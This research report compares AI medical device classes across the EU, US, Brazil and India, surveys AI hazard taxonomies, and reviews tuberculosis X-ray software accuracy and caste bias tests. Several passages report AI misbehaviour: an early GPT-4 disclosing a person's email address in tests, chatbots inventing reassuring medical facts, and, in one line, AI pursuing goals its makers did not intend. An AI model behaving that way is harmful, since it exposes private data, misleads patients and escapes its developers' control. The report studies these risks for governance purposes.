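Unique device identifiers could make the matching easier. Each is a code with a fixed part for the maker and model and a variable part for the batch or version. Anvisa (2026) describes the identifier as global, so the fixed part should in principle be the same wherever a maker sells the same model. Matching by name is less reliable. Ong and colleagues note that the retinopathy program known as IDx-DR in Europe is called LumineticsCore in the United States. The Korean study *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance* found that few of the brand names in the American device database appeared in Korea's register.

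Software is harder to match by identifier. In the EU, versions of a program with different interface languages must have different identifiers, according to *Medical Device Apps*, so the German and Portuguese versions of a program that reads X-rays would not match even if they used the same model. The EU also gives related versions a shared code, the Basic UDI-DI, but Anvisa does not list it among the fields in its database. Researchers would probably have to match what they could by identifier and the rest by hand.

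The European side of the test is becoming feasible. DNV's *EUDAMED mandatory use* lists risk class and intended purpose among the details makers must register. Makers had until 28 November 2026 to register devices already on sale, according to *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), a notice from the Irish regulator, HPRA. EUDAMED should therefore now hold many more products than Han and Ceross could use. The United States has had a public identifier database for years.

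Brazil's database, SIUD, will take longer. *Brazil's ANVISA Advances UDI Implementation* (Levy and Loh, 2026) reports that SIUD's data will be public and that the rules took effect on 1 March 2026. But registration becomes compulsory only in September 2029 for class IV, March 2030 for class III, March 2031 for class II and March 2032 for class I. The three medical test products would probably all be in class III, so a complete comparison would have to wait until 2030 for the Brazilian data. Makers may submit data earlier, but voluntary records would have the same weakness as the early European ones.

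SIUD will provide some of the data the test needs. According to Anvisa's preliminary guide, *Manual de uso do SIUD* (2025), it links each record to the product's registration or notification, which should let researchers find the product's class. It also has a category for software as a medical device and a yes/no field for AI, so researchers could identify AI products without searching for keywords. However, the guide marks the software category as compulsory but not the AI field, which makers might therefore leave blank. SIUD also doesn't ask for the intended purpose, so researchers would have to look that up elsewhere.

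Until 2030, researchers could search Anvisa's existing registrations for AI products that have FDA clearance or a European class. For India, they would probably have to do the same by hand with CDSCO's licences. A few dozen matched products would be enough to show whether large disagreements are common.

This test would still miss products on sale in only one country, including any that a maker kept out of a market because its class there was too demanding. It could not cover the benefit screener or a chatbot that the FDA chose not to review. It would also compare only the classes, so researchers would have to separately examine the duties attached to them.

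## Matching lists of AI hazards across governments and companies

Neither the benefit screener nor a chatbot that the FDA never reviews has a device class to compare across countries. Laws and company policies still mention harms these products can cause, such as biased scores or false medical advice, so researchers have tried matching hazards instead of classes. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is a good starting point because it draws its categories from government rules and company policies, not from academic papers. It covers generative AI, so it is more relevant to the symptom chatbot than to the X-ray reader.

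### From 24 documents to 314 categories

AIR 2024 draws on eight government documents and 16 policies from nine AI companies. Five of the government documents are Chinese, two are from the EU (the AI Act and the data protection law), and one is American, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The company policies mostly set out what customers may not do with a model.

The team read every line by hand, noted each risk that a document named explicitly, and gave similar risks the same name. It avoided language models because they might invent text. It then sorted 314 detailed risks into 45 groups, combined those into 16 broader groups, and placed these in four categories: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

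OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional had reviewed, and Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession. The team merged these rules into shared risks for legal, medical and financial advice, and kept accounting and government services as entries found only in Google's policy. Merging made the two policies comparable but removed their conditions. A hospital that had a doctor check every reply from the symptom chatbot would meet that part of OpenAI's rule, but the merged entry for medical advice no longer includes the review condition.

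The total of 314 partly reflects how the team counted. It multiplied three activities by 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, to get 60 discrimination entries, and treated privacy the same way to get 72. These two topics make up 42% of the list, so the total is a poor measure of how many distinct harms the documents mention.

### What the three governments share

The team compared the governments at the level of the 45 groups:

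| Government | Groups covered | Found only there |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 23 | Exploiting people's age, disability or social situation |
| United States | 16 or 20 (the paper gives both) | Displacing or disempowering workers |
| China | 23 | Disrupting social order; damaging someone's honour or reputation |

The paper counts seven groups common to all three but names ten, including automated decision-making, advice in heavily regulated industries, discrimination, misrepresentation and unfair market practices. Two of the ten, privacy violations and types of sensitive data, are multiplied together to form one group, so nine may be a fairer count.

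This agreement is weaker than it looks. The American row is based on an order that is no longer in force. The European figure includes risks that appear only in the laws' non-binding introductions, and the AI Act sets mandatory requirements for just seven of the 23 groups.

Policies that cover the same broad group can also differ in detail. Every company's policy covers harassment, but no company mentions more than six of its 11 detailed risks. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, cover more than 90% of the groups in China's rules on generative AI. The rules list medical information services as a concern, but one of the gaps is advice in regulated industries, which matters more to the symptom chatbot's users than most of the matches.

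### Five ways two entries can relate

An entry in a hazard list covers a set of possible incidents, so two entries can relate in five ways:

| Relation of entry A to entry B | Incidents covered |
|---|---|
| Same | Exactly the same ones |
| Narrower | A covers some of B's incidents and no others |
| Broader | A covers all of B's incidents and more |
| Overlapping | Some fall under both, and each entry also covers others |
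| None | No incident falls under both |

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar's *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) uses similar labels (exact, close, broad, narrow and related) to link their auditing company's 70 entries to 18 laws, standards and other lists.

The company Eticas marked its entry on leaks of personal data as an exact match for an entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of published risk lists. But the Eticas entry was narrower, because *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) defines the MIT entry to include correctly guessing private facts and losing confidential business information. If a model worked out from a woman's shopping that she was pregnant, the incident would fall under the MIT entry although nothing had leaked. An auditor who treated the two entries as the same could test for leaks, find none and wrongly conclude that the whole MIT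 entry was covered. Eticas has since broadened its entry to all sensitive information, so the match needs checking again.

A second entry, "unequal outcomes for protected groups", overlaps with two MIT entries, "unfair discrimination" and "unequal performance across groups". A benefit screener that marked applicants down for their religion belongs under unfair discrimination, while an X-ray reader that missed more cases in a minority group belongs under unequal performance. A one-to-one match would have to drop one of the MIT entries.

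Eticas also links this entry to two parts of the AI Act, the ban on social scoring and the duty to check training data for bias. Each link is defensible, but anyone who used the entry to match the two provisions to each other would confuse a banned practice with a duty to check data. Two provisions linked to the same entry are therefore not necessarily equivalent.

A third case is hallucination, which *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM's list of AI risks, defines as content that is inaccurate or untruthful with respect to a model's training data or input. It lists two related risks from other organisations, "confabulation" and "overreliance". Confabulation means much the same thing as hallucination, but overreliance only overlaps with it. If the symptom chatbot invents a reassuring fact and the patient believes it, both hallucination and overreliance apply. If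 the patient ignores the answer, only hallucination applies. A patient who stops seeing doctors because the chatbot is usually right is overrelying on accurate advice. A maker who treated the two as one problem might improve the model's accuracy and do nothing about misplaced trust.

India's CDSCO defines hallucination more narrowly than IBM does because its definition requires high confidence. A wrong answer that a chatbot hedged with "possibly" would fit IBM's definition but perhaps not CDSCO's.

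Some hazards have no match. AIR 2024 has no obvious entry for a tuberculosis case that the X-ray reader overlooks, because the list comes largely from prohibited uses and its sources exclude documents about general faults of AI models. The closest group, automated decision-making, doesn't fit because a clinician decides, but a program that always picks the closest category would choose it anyway. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026), which sorts the risks that companies report to investors, calls this the spurious mapping problem. People make forced matches too. AIR 2024 files the exploitation of vulnerable people under "perpetuating harmful beliefs", although an app could pressure people with dementia into buying things without spreading any belief about them.

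### Newer lists and the links between them

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, drew about 770 risks from 43 lists, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). By December 2025 it held 1,725 risks from 74 lists, including AIR 2024.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks by revising an existing taxonomy of language model risks to accommodate the rest. The revised taxonomy has 24 categories in seven domains. About 87% of the risks fitted, and most of the others were too vague or were not really risks. The average list covered eight of the 24 categories. Two lists of eight categories chosen at random would share fewer than three on average. Real lists probably share more, because popular topics recur, but most pairs will still differ in many of the categories they cover.

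The repository helps readers see that two lists use "privacy" for different problems, such as leaked training data and government surveillance. It does not record how one list's entry relates to another's. One person coded each risk and put it in the single most relevant category, even if it belonged in several. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious use.

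IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, which Bagehorn and colleagues released with IBM's own list of AI hazards, stores the links between that list, AIR 2024, the MIT repository and others, along with the type of each link. Users can add their own lists, so an Indian hospital could add CDSCO's hazards. *GAF-Guard* (2025) builds on IBM's tools to manage the risks of language models in use. Bagehorn and colleagues do not report how often two people would draw the same link.

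Governments make official tables, usually called crosswalks, that pair passages in two documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published crosswalks between its voluntary risk management framework and guidance from Singapore and Japan. It does not appear to have published any for guidance from Brazil or India.

A crosswalk that looks complete can still mislead. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It argues that most crosswalks pair up controls but neglect differences in legal force, scope and the definition of risk. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, while the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to a particular system. A company could follow the standard well and still sell a program that failed the Act's requirements. The paper therefore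 keeps the risk verdicts under each document separate.

### How often people agree on a match

The best measurement comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of company documents. It used a language model to label passages with the 24 MIT categories, then had people independently label a random sample of 500. Agreement between two coders was the number of labels they shared divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If one coder chose privacy and fraud and another chose privacy and false information, they shared one label out of three and scored 0.33.

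Pairs of people had agreement scores between 0.48 and 0.64 on average, and the model paired with a person scored between 0.51 and 0.76, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But two careful readers using the same 24 definitions differed on a substantial share of the labels. They also disagreed on the simpler question of whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, with scores from 0.43 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

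Matching two lists is probably harder than labelling passages, because the coder has to interpret two short definitions and decide how they relate. None of the projects that link lists appears to have measured how well coders agree on the matches. Eticas relies on its own auditors and treats its matches as tentative.

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a larger matching project that covers laws and other official documents. CSET and MIT compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose one model and used it on more than 950. Six documents are too few to show how the model handles unfamiliar legal systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the results as indicative and has not finished validating them.

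### Whose documents are missing

AIR 2024 drew on no Brazilian or Indian policies, and later lists have added little coverage of either country. None of the nine lists MIT added in December 2025 is a Brazilian or Indian policy. Eticas links its entries to European, American, Chinese and international documents, but none from Brazil or India. The MIT and CSET map covers many countries, but most of its documents are American.

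MIT's selection rules make the gap likely to persist. The repository excludes lists that are not in English or that cover a single place or sector. The Brazilian medical council's resolution fails all three conditions, while CDSCO's list of hazards for medical software is in English but covers one country and one sector. Slattery and colleagues lacked the resources to translate other languages and wanted lists with a broad scope. Those reasons are understandable, but a list that leaves out national documents cannot show which hazards only one country recognises.

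A country's concerns can be covered even when the country is missing from the sources. AIR 2024, for example, includes caste among its 20 protected characteristics, although a label for caste bias does not provide a way to test for it.

*Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) surveys AI rules in ten regions, including India and Brazil, and examines how well ISO standards address their ethical risks. Its detailed case studies cover only the EU, Colorado and China. Sankaran mistakes Brazil's bill for a law enacted in 2024, and the law covered in the Colorado case study has since been replaced. A mapping can go out of date within a year, and one that covers many countries needs people who follow each country's rules.

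### Why a matched hazard gives no tier or class

Even if every country agreed on exactly what "unequal performance across groups" meant, a regulator would learn nothing about a product's class from that entry, because all four test products can perform unequally, including the benefit screener, which has no class. A product's class or tier depends on its purpose and, in some schemes, on who uses it, and hazard lists usually record neither. The MIT repository also leaves out how likely or severe each risk is.

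Matching lists can even lose a risk tier that the original document stated clearly. The AIR 2024 paper describes exploiting vulnerable people and using subliminal or manipulative techniques as "high-risk" categories under the AI Act. The Act bans harmful practices of both kinds. A maker that relied on the paper might prepare documentation for a product it could not legally sell.

Scores for how well a document covers a hazard do not help either. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) scores each document from 1 to 3 on how extensively it discusses each MIT risk. A voluntary guideline with several paragraphs on bias could outscore a law that bans a biased practice in one sentence.

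Eticas does attach levels to hazards, but only after testing a product. Galdon Clavell and colleagues took published results for an early version of GPT-4, which had someone's email address in its context and could reveal it:

| Examples of leaking shown to the model | Rate of disclosure | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The hazard was the same in each test, but the severity ranged from 1 to 5. Eticas is stricter when a model reveals training data than when it reveals what a user has just typed in, because the person affected may not know about the first kind of leak. The top severity starts at a rate of 30% for training data and 60% for user input. Eticas chose these thresholds and describes them as a first attempt. The resulting severity is an auditor's grade and has no legal effect on a device's class.

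A vocabulary can help a company find its product's risk tier if it also describes how the product is used. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) built a machine-readable vocabulary around questions that include what a system is for and whether it is high-risk under the Act. It helps identify only the European tier, and other countries would need their own questions. Such a vocabulary also needs a lot of upkeep, since the team had to follow seven versions of the AI Act before it became law, and the EU amended it again in July 2026.

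### Whether a shared vocabulary is useful anyway

Supporters of these lists can reply that a shared vocabulary can be useful without producing a tier. Saeri and colleagues could count which risks companies acknowledge only because they applied the same list to every company. Of the world's 100 largest listed companies, 32 publicly acknowledged no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged that AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend. Similarly, AIR 2024 found that no company policy addressed harm to workers.

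Saeri and colleagues also point to climate reporting, where companies first used inconsistent terms, then adopted a common framework, and eventually had to report by law. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The example supports a common vocabulary as groundwork for regulation, but it is weak evidence that a vocabulary would change much by itself, because the cut followed a legal duty to report.

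Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that mapping personal data leaks once provides evidence for seven frameworks at the conceptual level. That can save an auditor time, but the seven frameworks do not require the same proof. The main danger is that a busy buyer might mistake a row of matches for a row of passed checks. Recording the type of each match, including "none", would reduce this risk with little extra work.

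Hazard lists are most useful to device regulators as a set of questions. A Brazilian reviewer relying on an American file could use the entry for unequal performance as a prompt to look for accuracy results by patient group. The reviewer would still have to decide whether those results applied to patients in Brazil.

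## Tuberculosis X-ray software whose error rates change with the population

Researchers have closely studied whether accuracy results from one country apply to patients in another when AI software looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Several companies sell such software, and it does the same job as the X-ray reader. The reader probably has equivalent classes in Europe and Brazil, and its class does not depend on which patients a clinic serves. But the share of tuberculosis cases that real products miss varies between groups of patients.

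### From an image to a referral

The software standardises the size of the image, finds the lungs and looks for abnormal areas inside them. *Beyond accuracy* describes these steps for CAD4TB, a Dutch product that also colours the suspicious areas on a heat map. The software then gives a score, usually from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1. Developers train such software on X-rays from people whose sputum a laboratory has tested for tuberculosis. According to *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, the Indian company Qure.ai trained its product, qXR, on about 100,000 such X-rays.

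A higher score means that tuberculosis is more likely, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, warns that a score of 30 on one product does not indicate the same likelihood of illness as a score of 30 on another.

The clinic or screening programme then chooses a threshold score. People at or above it have a sputum test, which looks for the bacteria in what they cough up, and the others usually go home. Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so the clinic finds more cases but pays for more sputum tests. The World Health Organization (WHO) set minimum targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a test that decides who needs further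 testing.

### One threshold in two towns

Suppose a health ministry buys one program and sets the threshold at 50 out of 100 everywhere. It screens 1,000 people in each of two towns, and 40 in each have tuberculosis. In Northtown, most of the patients have advanced disease that is easy to see on an X-ray. In Southtown, many also have HIV, and their tuberculosis is harder to see. All the numbers are invented.

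| | Northtown, threshold 50 | Southtown, threshold 50 | Southtown, threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 36 | 24 | 36 |
| Cases missed | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Healthy people flagged | 96 | 96 | 288 |
| Sputum tests | 132 | 120 | 324 |

At the same threshold, the program misses 10% of cases in Northtown and 40% in Southtown. The ministry would have trouble noticing, because about the same number of people need a sputum test in both towns and the 16 people the program missed have gone home. A threshold of 30 would reduce Southtown's missed cases to four but require nearly three times as many sputum tests. If the town could not afford them, it would have to accept more missed cases than Northtown.

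The product has the same device class in both towns because the hazard is the same and only its probability differs. This is harmless as long as someone else checks the probability.

### Why the scores shift

Tuberculosis can leave scars in the lungs, and the software may mistake them for active disease. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* compared software scores with PET–CT scans in people without symptoms. Scores were higher in people whose scans suggested old, inactive tuberculosis than in people with normal lungs or other kinds of damage. A clinic with many former tuberculosis patients is therefore likely to have more false alarms.

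The errors HIV causes are mostly missed cases, because people with HIV often develop tuberculosis with few bacteria in the lungs and little visible damage. Tuberculosis with few bacteria is harder to spot in other patients too. The review *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Drug Resistance Prediction* reports that in a hospital in Karachi, qXR found 96% of cases in which a microscope could detect bacteria in the sputum and 80% of the others.

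Older people get higher scores from the X-ray software qXR for reasons unrelated to tuberculosis. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, used it to screen 52,835 people in Uganda. About 26% of those aged 40 and over scored 0.1 or more, compared with 9% of younger people, although tuberculosis was about equally common in both groups. Other lung conditions probably account for most of the gap.

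X-ray equipment can affect the scores because the software analyses only the image, and a scanned film differs from a digital image in ways unrelated to the patient. A new version of the software can also change the scores. In a South African community programme, three successive versions of CAD4TB were about equally accurate, but their best thresholds were 40, 47 and 20. A clinic that installed the newest version and kept the threshold at 47 would probably miss many cases.

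### What WHO recommended

In 2021 WHO conditionally recommended that this software may replace human readers for people aged 15 and over, in screening, which covers people who have not sought care, and in triage, which sorts patients who come to a clinic. WHO (2021) rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Its experts had reviewed three products, all of which had a European CE mark by January 2020.

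The experts assessed each product with its threshold set to find 90% of cases. At that setting, specificity ranged from 23% to 66% in screening studies, according to a later WHO draft (2024), and from 25% to 79% in triage studies. Human readers' specificity in screening ranged from 14% to 63%. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that the software and human ranges overlapped so much that the experts considered the software accurate compared with people.

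A buyer could therefore learn little from the CE mark about how many false alarms to expect. WHO advised programmes to calibrate the threshold locally, then keep comparing the software's results with human readings and sputum results and tracking the share of images it flags. The toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* explains how to do this.

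In Southtown, for example, the monitoring cannot show how many cases the software misses, because the share of flagged images looks normal and only people the software flagged have sputum results. A screening programme can measure this only by also testing some people who score below the threshold.

WHO (2025) repeated the recommendation, still as a conditional one, in a guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses. In June 2025 it named six products that met its standards, after the diagnostics foundation FIND had tested candidates on an independent platform. WHO does not yet recommend the software for children under 15, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), the announcement as reposted by EATG, a European HIV patient group. WHO's report on FIND's tests treats community screening and health facilities separately, so approval does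 not mean that one accuracy figure applies to all uses. In August 2025, WHO (2025) also published new targets for screening tests. Sung and colleagues report a minimum specificity of 60% for one type, the high-sensitivity screening test.

### Brazilian prisons

For *Evaluation of chest X-ray with automated interpretation algorithms for mass tuberculosis screening* (2022), Soares, de Oliveira and colleagues took an X-ray machine in a truck to three men's prisons in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul between 2017 and 2019. Their main analysis covered 2,075 prisoners who could produce sputum, of whom 259 had tuberculosis. They ran CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit, a Korean product, on the same X-rays.

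At the makers' recommended thresholds, Lunit missed 52 of the 259 cases and qXR missed 66. When Soares and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to find 90% of cases, specificity was 84% for Lunit, 74% for qXR and 62% for CAD4TB, so CAD4TB fell short of WHO's target.

Past tuberculosis made a much bigger difference than the choice of product. About 14% of the prisoners had had the disease before, and all three products had specificity below 50% in that group, meaning they would flag more than half of the former patients who were no longer ill. For prisoners who had never had tuberculosis, any Lunit threshold between 0.04 and 0.15 met both WHO targets. For former patients, specificity reached 70% only at a threshold of 0.73 or higher, and no threshold met both targets. Choosing a threshold locally therefore does not help these prisoners, who need another test.

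The prisoners who could produce sputum had more symptoms and more past tuberculosis than the others, which may have affected the results. Soares and colleagues found similar overall accuracy when they included everyone they had screened, but they had no sputum results for most of the people they added.

A later evaluation in the same state did not find this problem. In *Evaluation of an ultra-portable X-ray system with automated interpretation*, Salindri, Bampi and colleagues (2025) screened 3,399 men in one prison in 2023 and 2024, using a portable digital X-ray machine and a newer version of Lunit. They found 139 cases of tuberculosis. The software separated ill from healthy prisoners about equally well whether or not they had had tuberculosis more than two years earlier.

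This does not fully contradict the earlier result, because Salindri and colleagues compared how well the scores ranked ill people above healthy ones, and two groups can have equally good rankings but need different thresholds. Only 40 of the former patients were ill, so the comparison could also have missed a moderate difference. Still, their finding is a good reason not to assume that the earlier failure applies to every prison, machine and version.

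The scores differed sharply between the two evaluations. On a scale of 0 to 100, about 70% of the healthy prisoners without past tuberculosis scored below 4 in the first evaluation. In the second, half of all the healthy prisoners scored above 29. A programme that kept a threshold of 10 from the first evaluation would have flagged most of the prisoners in the second. The X-ray machine, the software version or the mix of prisoners could explain the shift, but the two evaluations can't separate these causes. Salindri and colleagues warn against using their thresholds in other populations.

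### Evaluations in India and elsewhere

*Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis* tested qXR at an Indian referral hospital, on X-rays from 317 people with tuberculosis and 612 without. Sensitivity was 71% and specificity 80% at the threshold that best balanced the two. qXR is an Indian product, so local origin did not guarantee that it would meet the 90% target. Radiologists who read the same kind of X-ray found only 56% of cases, so a clinic that rejected the software for missing too many cases might have missed more without it. The study compared known cases with known non-cases from past records, so it is a weaker guide to everyday use than a test on patients as they arrive.

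Researchers compared five products on 3,927 adults with a lasting cough at clinics in seven countries. Most of the products did about as well in India as they did overall. At a single threshold, CAD4TB found 90% of cases across the seven countries, but the share ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5% in the country where it did best. Raising Tanzania's figure to 90% would have cut specificity there to about 48%. In South Africa, CAD4TB met both WHO targets without adjustment. Each country had few enough cases that chance could explain some of the differences in sensitivity. Diabetes made little difference to accuracy.

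The Ugandan screening programme is the largest of these evaluations. Sung and colleagues estimated that qXR found 79% of cases at the maker's threshold of 0.5 and 90% at 0.1. However, they did not collect sputum from people who scored below 0.1, and assumed that one in 1,000 of them had tuberculosis. If the true figure were three in 1,000, the estimated national rate, the software would have found only 66% of cases at the maker's threshold. The result therefore depends more on the assumption about untested people than on which of the two thresholds is used.

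Sung and colleagues also worked out the score at which about 2% of each group would test positive, which was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. A score of 0.6 would therefore justify a sputum test for a 30-year-old man but not for a 50-year-old woman. Separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9%, with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the right general threshold for the population matters more than varying it by age and sex.

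*Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* reports that InferRead DR Chest had a specificity of 39% at its chosen threshold among people screened in Lusaka, 37% of whom had HIV. CAD4TB and qXR were more accurate overall on the same population, so the low specificity was partly due to the product. An early comparison in Nepal and Cameroon, *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, found that the same cutoff gave different results at each site, although all three products it tested ranked patients very well.

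### Whether the law requires a local test

No device class or AI tier in the four jurisdictions reliably requires testing the software on the patients it will serve, though several rules come close.

In India, a foreign sale certificate can spare an importer a clinical investigation, but it is not evidence that the software is accurate in Indian patients. The field evaluations show that accuracy can differ between populations, which gives CDSCO good grounds to refuse to waive a study when tuberculosis software has no approved Indian predecessor. CDSCO asks for evidence on Indian patient groups for AI software in every class, so the request does not depend on the software's class.

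**Brazil.** Anvisa's software rules do not require Brazilian test data. The closest thing to a local test in the AI tiers is the validation that the medical council expects of hospitals for high-risk systems. But the council does not say that hospitals must validate on their own patients, and many hospitals would rate X-ray software as medium-risk. A prison screening programme not run by a medical institution might have no risk level.

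**United States.** The FDA has written special controls for one class II type of software that analyses medical images. They require enough test cases from important patient groups and different kinds of imaging equipment to estimate accuracy for each. The controls apply only to that device type, so other class II products can be exempt from them. They also concern the population the maker intends the product for, which will usually be American.

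Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to describing the problem. Data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where its maker intends it to be used, as far as the intended purpose requires. This would catch some failures. For example, a notified body could object if a maker sold software for screening prisoners but had tested it only on hospital patients.

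Article 10 would miss other problems. A maker that described its setting as "adults in hospitals" could satisfy the rule with data from a few European hospitals, and the Act would not oblige it to test the software in Uganda before exporting it there. The rule also covers the maker's data, not the threshold a clinic later chooses. The Act does require instructions that help users understand the system's accuracy, and it requires users to monitor how the system works. Those duties could help a clinic once they apply to medical devices.

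In its 2024 draft on what makers should submit for prequalification, a voluntary WHO check on medical products, WHO asks for more than any of these rules require. Test data should come from at least two WHO regions and include people with HIV and people who have had tuberculosis. Makers should state whether they recommend different thresholds for different groups or countries, and at least one study should take place in the field with the intended users. WHO warns that accuracy is unlikely to hold up in everyday use because thresholds will drift out of calibration. Even so, a product could pass without any test in the country that buys it.

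### The cost of requiring one

Requiring every country to test every product would be expensive. For a study of screening software in a population where 2% have tuberculosis, the draft recommends more than 15,350 participants. A maker might stay out of small countries, and people there would lose a tool that may outperform the available human readers. Each new software version could also require another study.

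A simpler check can still be useful. Salindri and colleagues calculated that they needed about 89 cases, or 2,225 people in a prison where 4% were ill, to estimate sensitivity to within about six percentage points. The Stop TB Partnership lists four ways to choose a threshold, from "set and forget" to a full calibration study. Between these, a programme can start with a provisional threshold and adjust it as results come in. Sung and colleagues similarly lowered their threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later. In 2026, *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* tested a practical form of calibration in a screening programme in Manila.

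Requiring a test in each country is also the wrong approach, because a trial on Brazilian outpatients might have gone well without showing how the software performs on former tuberculosis patients in prison. It would make more sense to require makers to publish separate results for people with HIV, people with past tuberculosis, different age groups and different X-ray machines, and to require each large programme to check its threshold before relying on it. The programme's budget should then include sputum tests for a sample of people who score below the threshold.

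Reviewers can ask for accuracy by patient group whatever a device's class, so these differences in error rates arguably have little to do with classification. But a regulator that relies on a foreign approval, as Anvisa can, may be relying on tests of patients very different from those in a Brazilian prison.

### Local evidence under an international standard

Local data showed the problem with former patients, but the framework for evaluating the software was not local. Soares and colleagues, who worked mostly at Brazilian institutions, compared foreign products on Brazilian prisoners and judged them against WHO's targets, with funding partly from the US National Institutes of Health. Earlier work in other countries had already linked past tuberculosis to lower specificity. The prison evaluation confirmed this and measured how bad the problem was in a place where former patients are common.

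WHO's draft lists past tuberculosis among the factors that makers should consider, so an imported checklist can lead testers to check for its effect. A general AI hazard list is less likely to do so, because an entry such as "unequal performance across groups" doesn't specify which groups to compare. Comparing only race and sex would not have revealed the gap, and sex could not be compared in the prison because it held no women.

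The case is therefore stronger evidence for local testing than for local hazard lists. A Brazilian list might have led researchers to former prisoners or former patients sooner, but there is no evidence that it would have. To find the problem, the researchers needed X-rays, sputum results and a record of who had been ill before, not a change in the device class.

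## Caste bias and other hazards found by locally built tests

Caste bias may support the case for local hazard lists better than the tuberculosis software did. A widely used American test of bias in language models has no questions about caste, so a model could pass it and still be biased against people at the bottom of the caste system. Hazards like this are a large part of the case for the India-specific risk framework that India's AI guidelines call for.

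### Caste and American bias tests

Caste is a system of ranked social groups in South Asia, especially in India. People inherit their caste, and most marry within it. Brahmins, traditionally priests and scholars, are at the top. Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", are at the bottom and were traditionally made to do work such as cleaning sewers and removing dead animals. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, but discrimination continues. Strangers can often guess someone's caste from their surname.

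The American test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), covers age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, socio-economic status and sexual orientation. A Brahmin and a Dalit can be the same in all nine respects, so questions that contrast Black and white people, or men and women, can't show whether a model treats people differently by caste. Socio-economic status comes closest, but a wealthy Dalit can still face caste discrimination.

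Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, made the original argument that Western fairness methods fail in India. The Google Research team carried out 36 interviews and analysed how people talked about AI systems in use there. Besides the choice of groups, they object to the usual assumption that data are reliable, because socio-economic factors in India can make data unreliable. For example, if clinics in poor districts keep few records, an audit that compares groups will have the least evidence about the patients most at risk. The team also found that developers seemed to apply double standards and that AI inspired unquestioning hope, which probably makes people less likely to challenge it.

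They warned that adapting a model's fairness to India could be "window dressing" because the distance between models and oppressed communities is large. They wanted better data and models, and more power over AI for those communities. Adding caste to a bias test would address only part of their criticism.

### Indian tests of language models

In *Indian-BhED*, Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues (2023) wrote 229 English test sentences, 106 on caste and 123 on religion. Each has a stereotyped version and a reversed one. For example, one version calls a respected man a Brahmin and the other calls him a Dalit. For most of the ten models tested, they measured how often the model treated the stereotyped version as more likely, after allowing for how common each group's name is. A balanced model would score about 50%. They also gave the ten models 386 sentences on race and 159 on gender from an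 American test.

| Model | Caste | Religion in India | Race in the US | Gender in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 61% | 66% | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 70% | 62% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 76% | 60% | 67% |

The models behind these averages differed a lot. Caste scores were higher than both American scores in six models but lower than both in four, including Mistral 7B. With only 106 caste sentences, a balanced model could score anywhere from about 40% to 60% by chance, and five of the ten models were in that range. The result for GPT-3.5 is far too high to be chance. Religion scored higher than race and gender in all ten models, but BBQ already covers religion. The Indian and American sentences had different authors, so some of the difference may come from how they were written.

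*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adapts BBQ to India. A BBQ question describes two people and asks which one fits a stereotype. For example, it might describe a Dalit student and a Brahmin student who sat an exam and ask who failed. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A longer version of the question includes who failed, to test whether the model puts the stereotype ahead of the facts.

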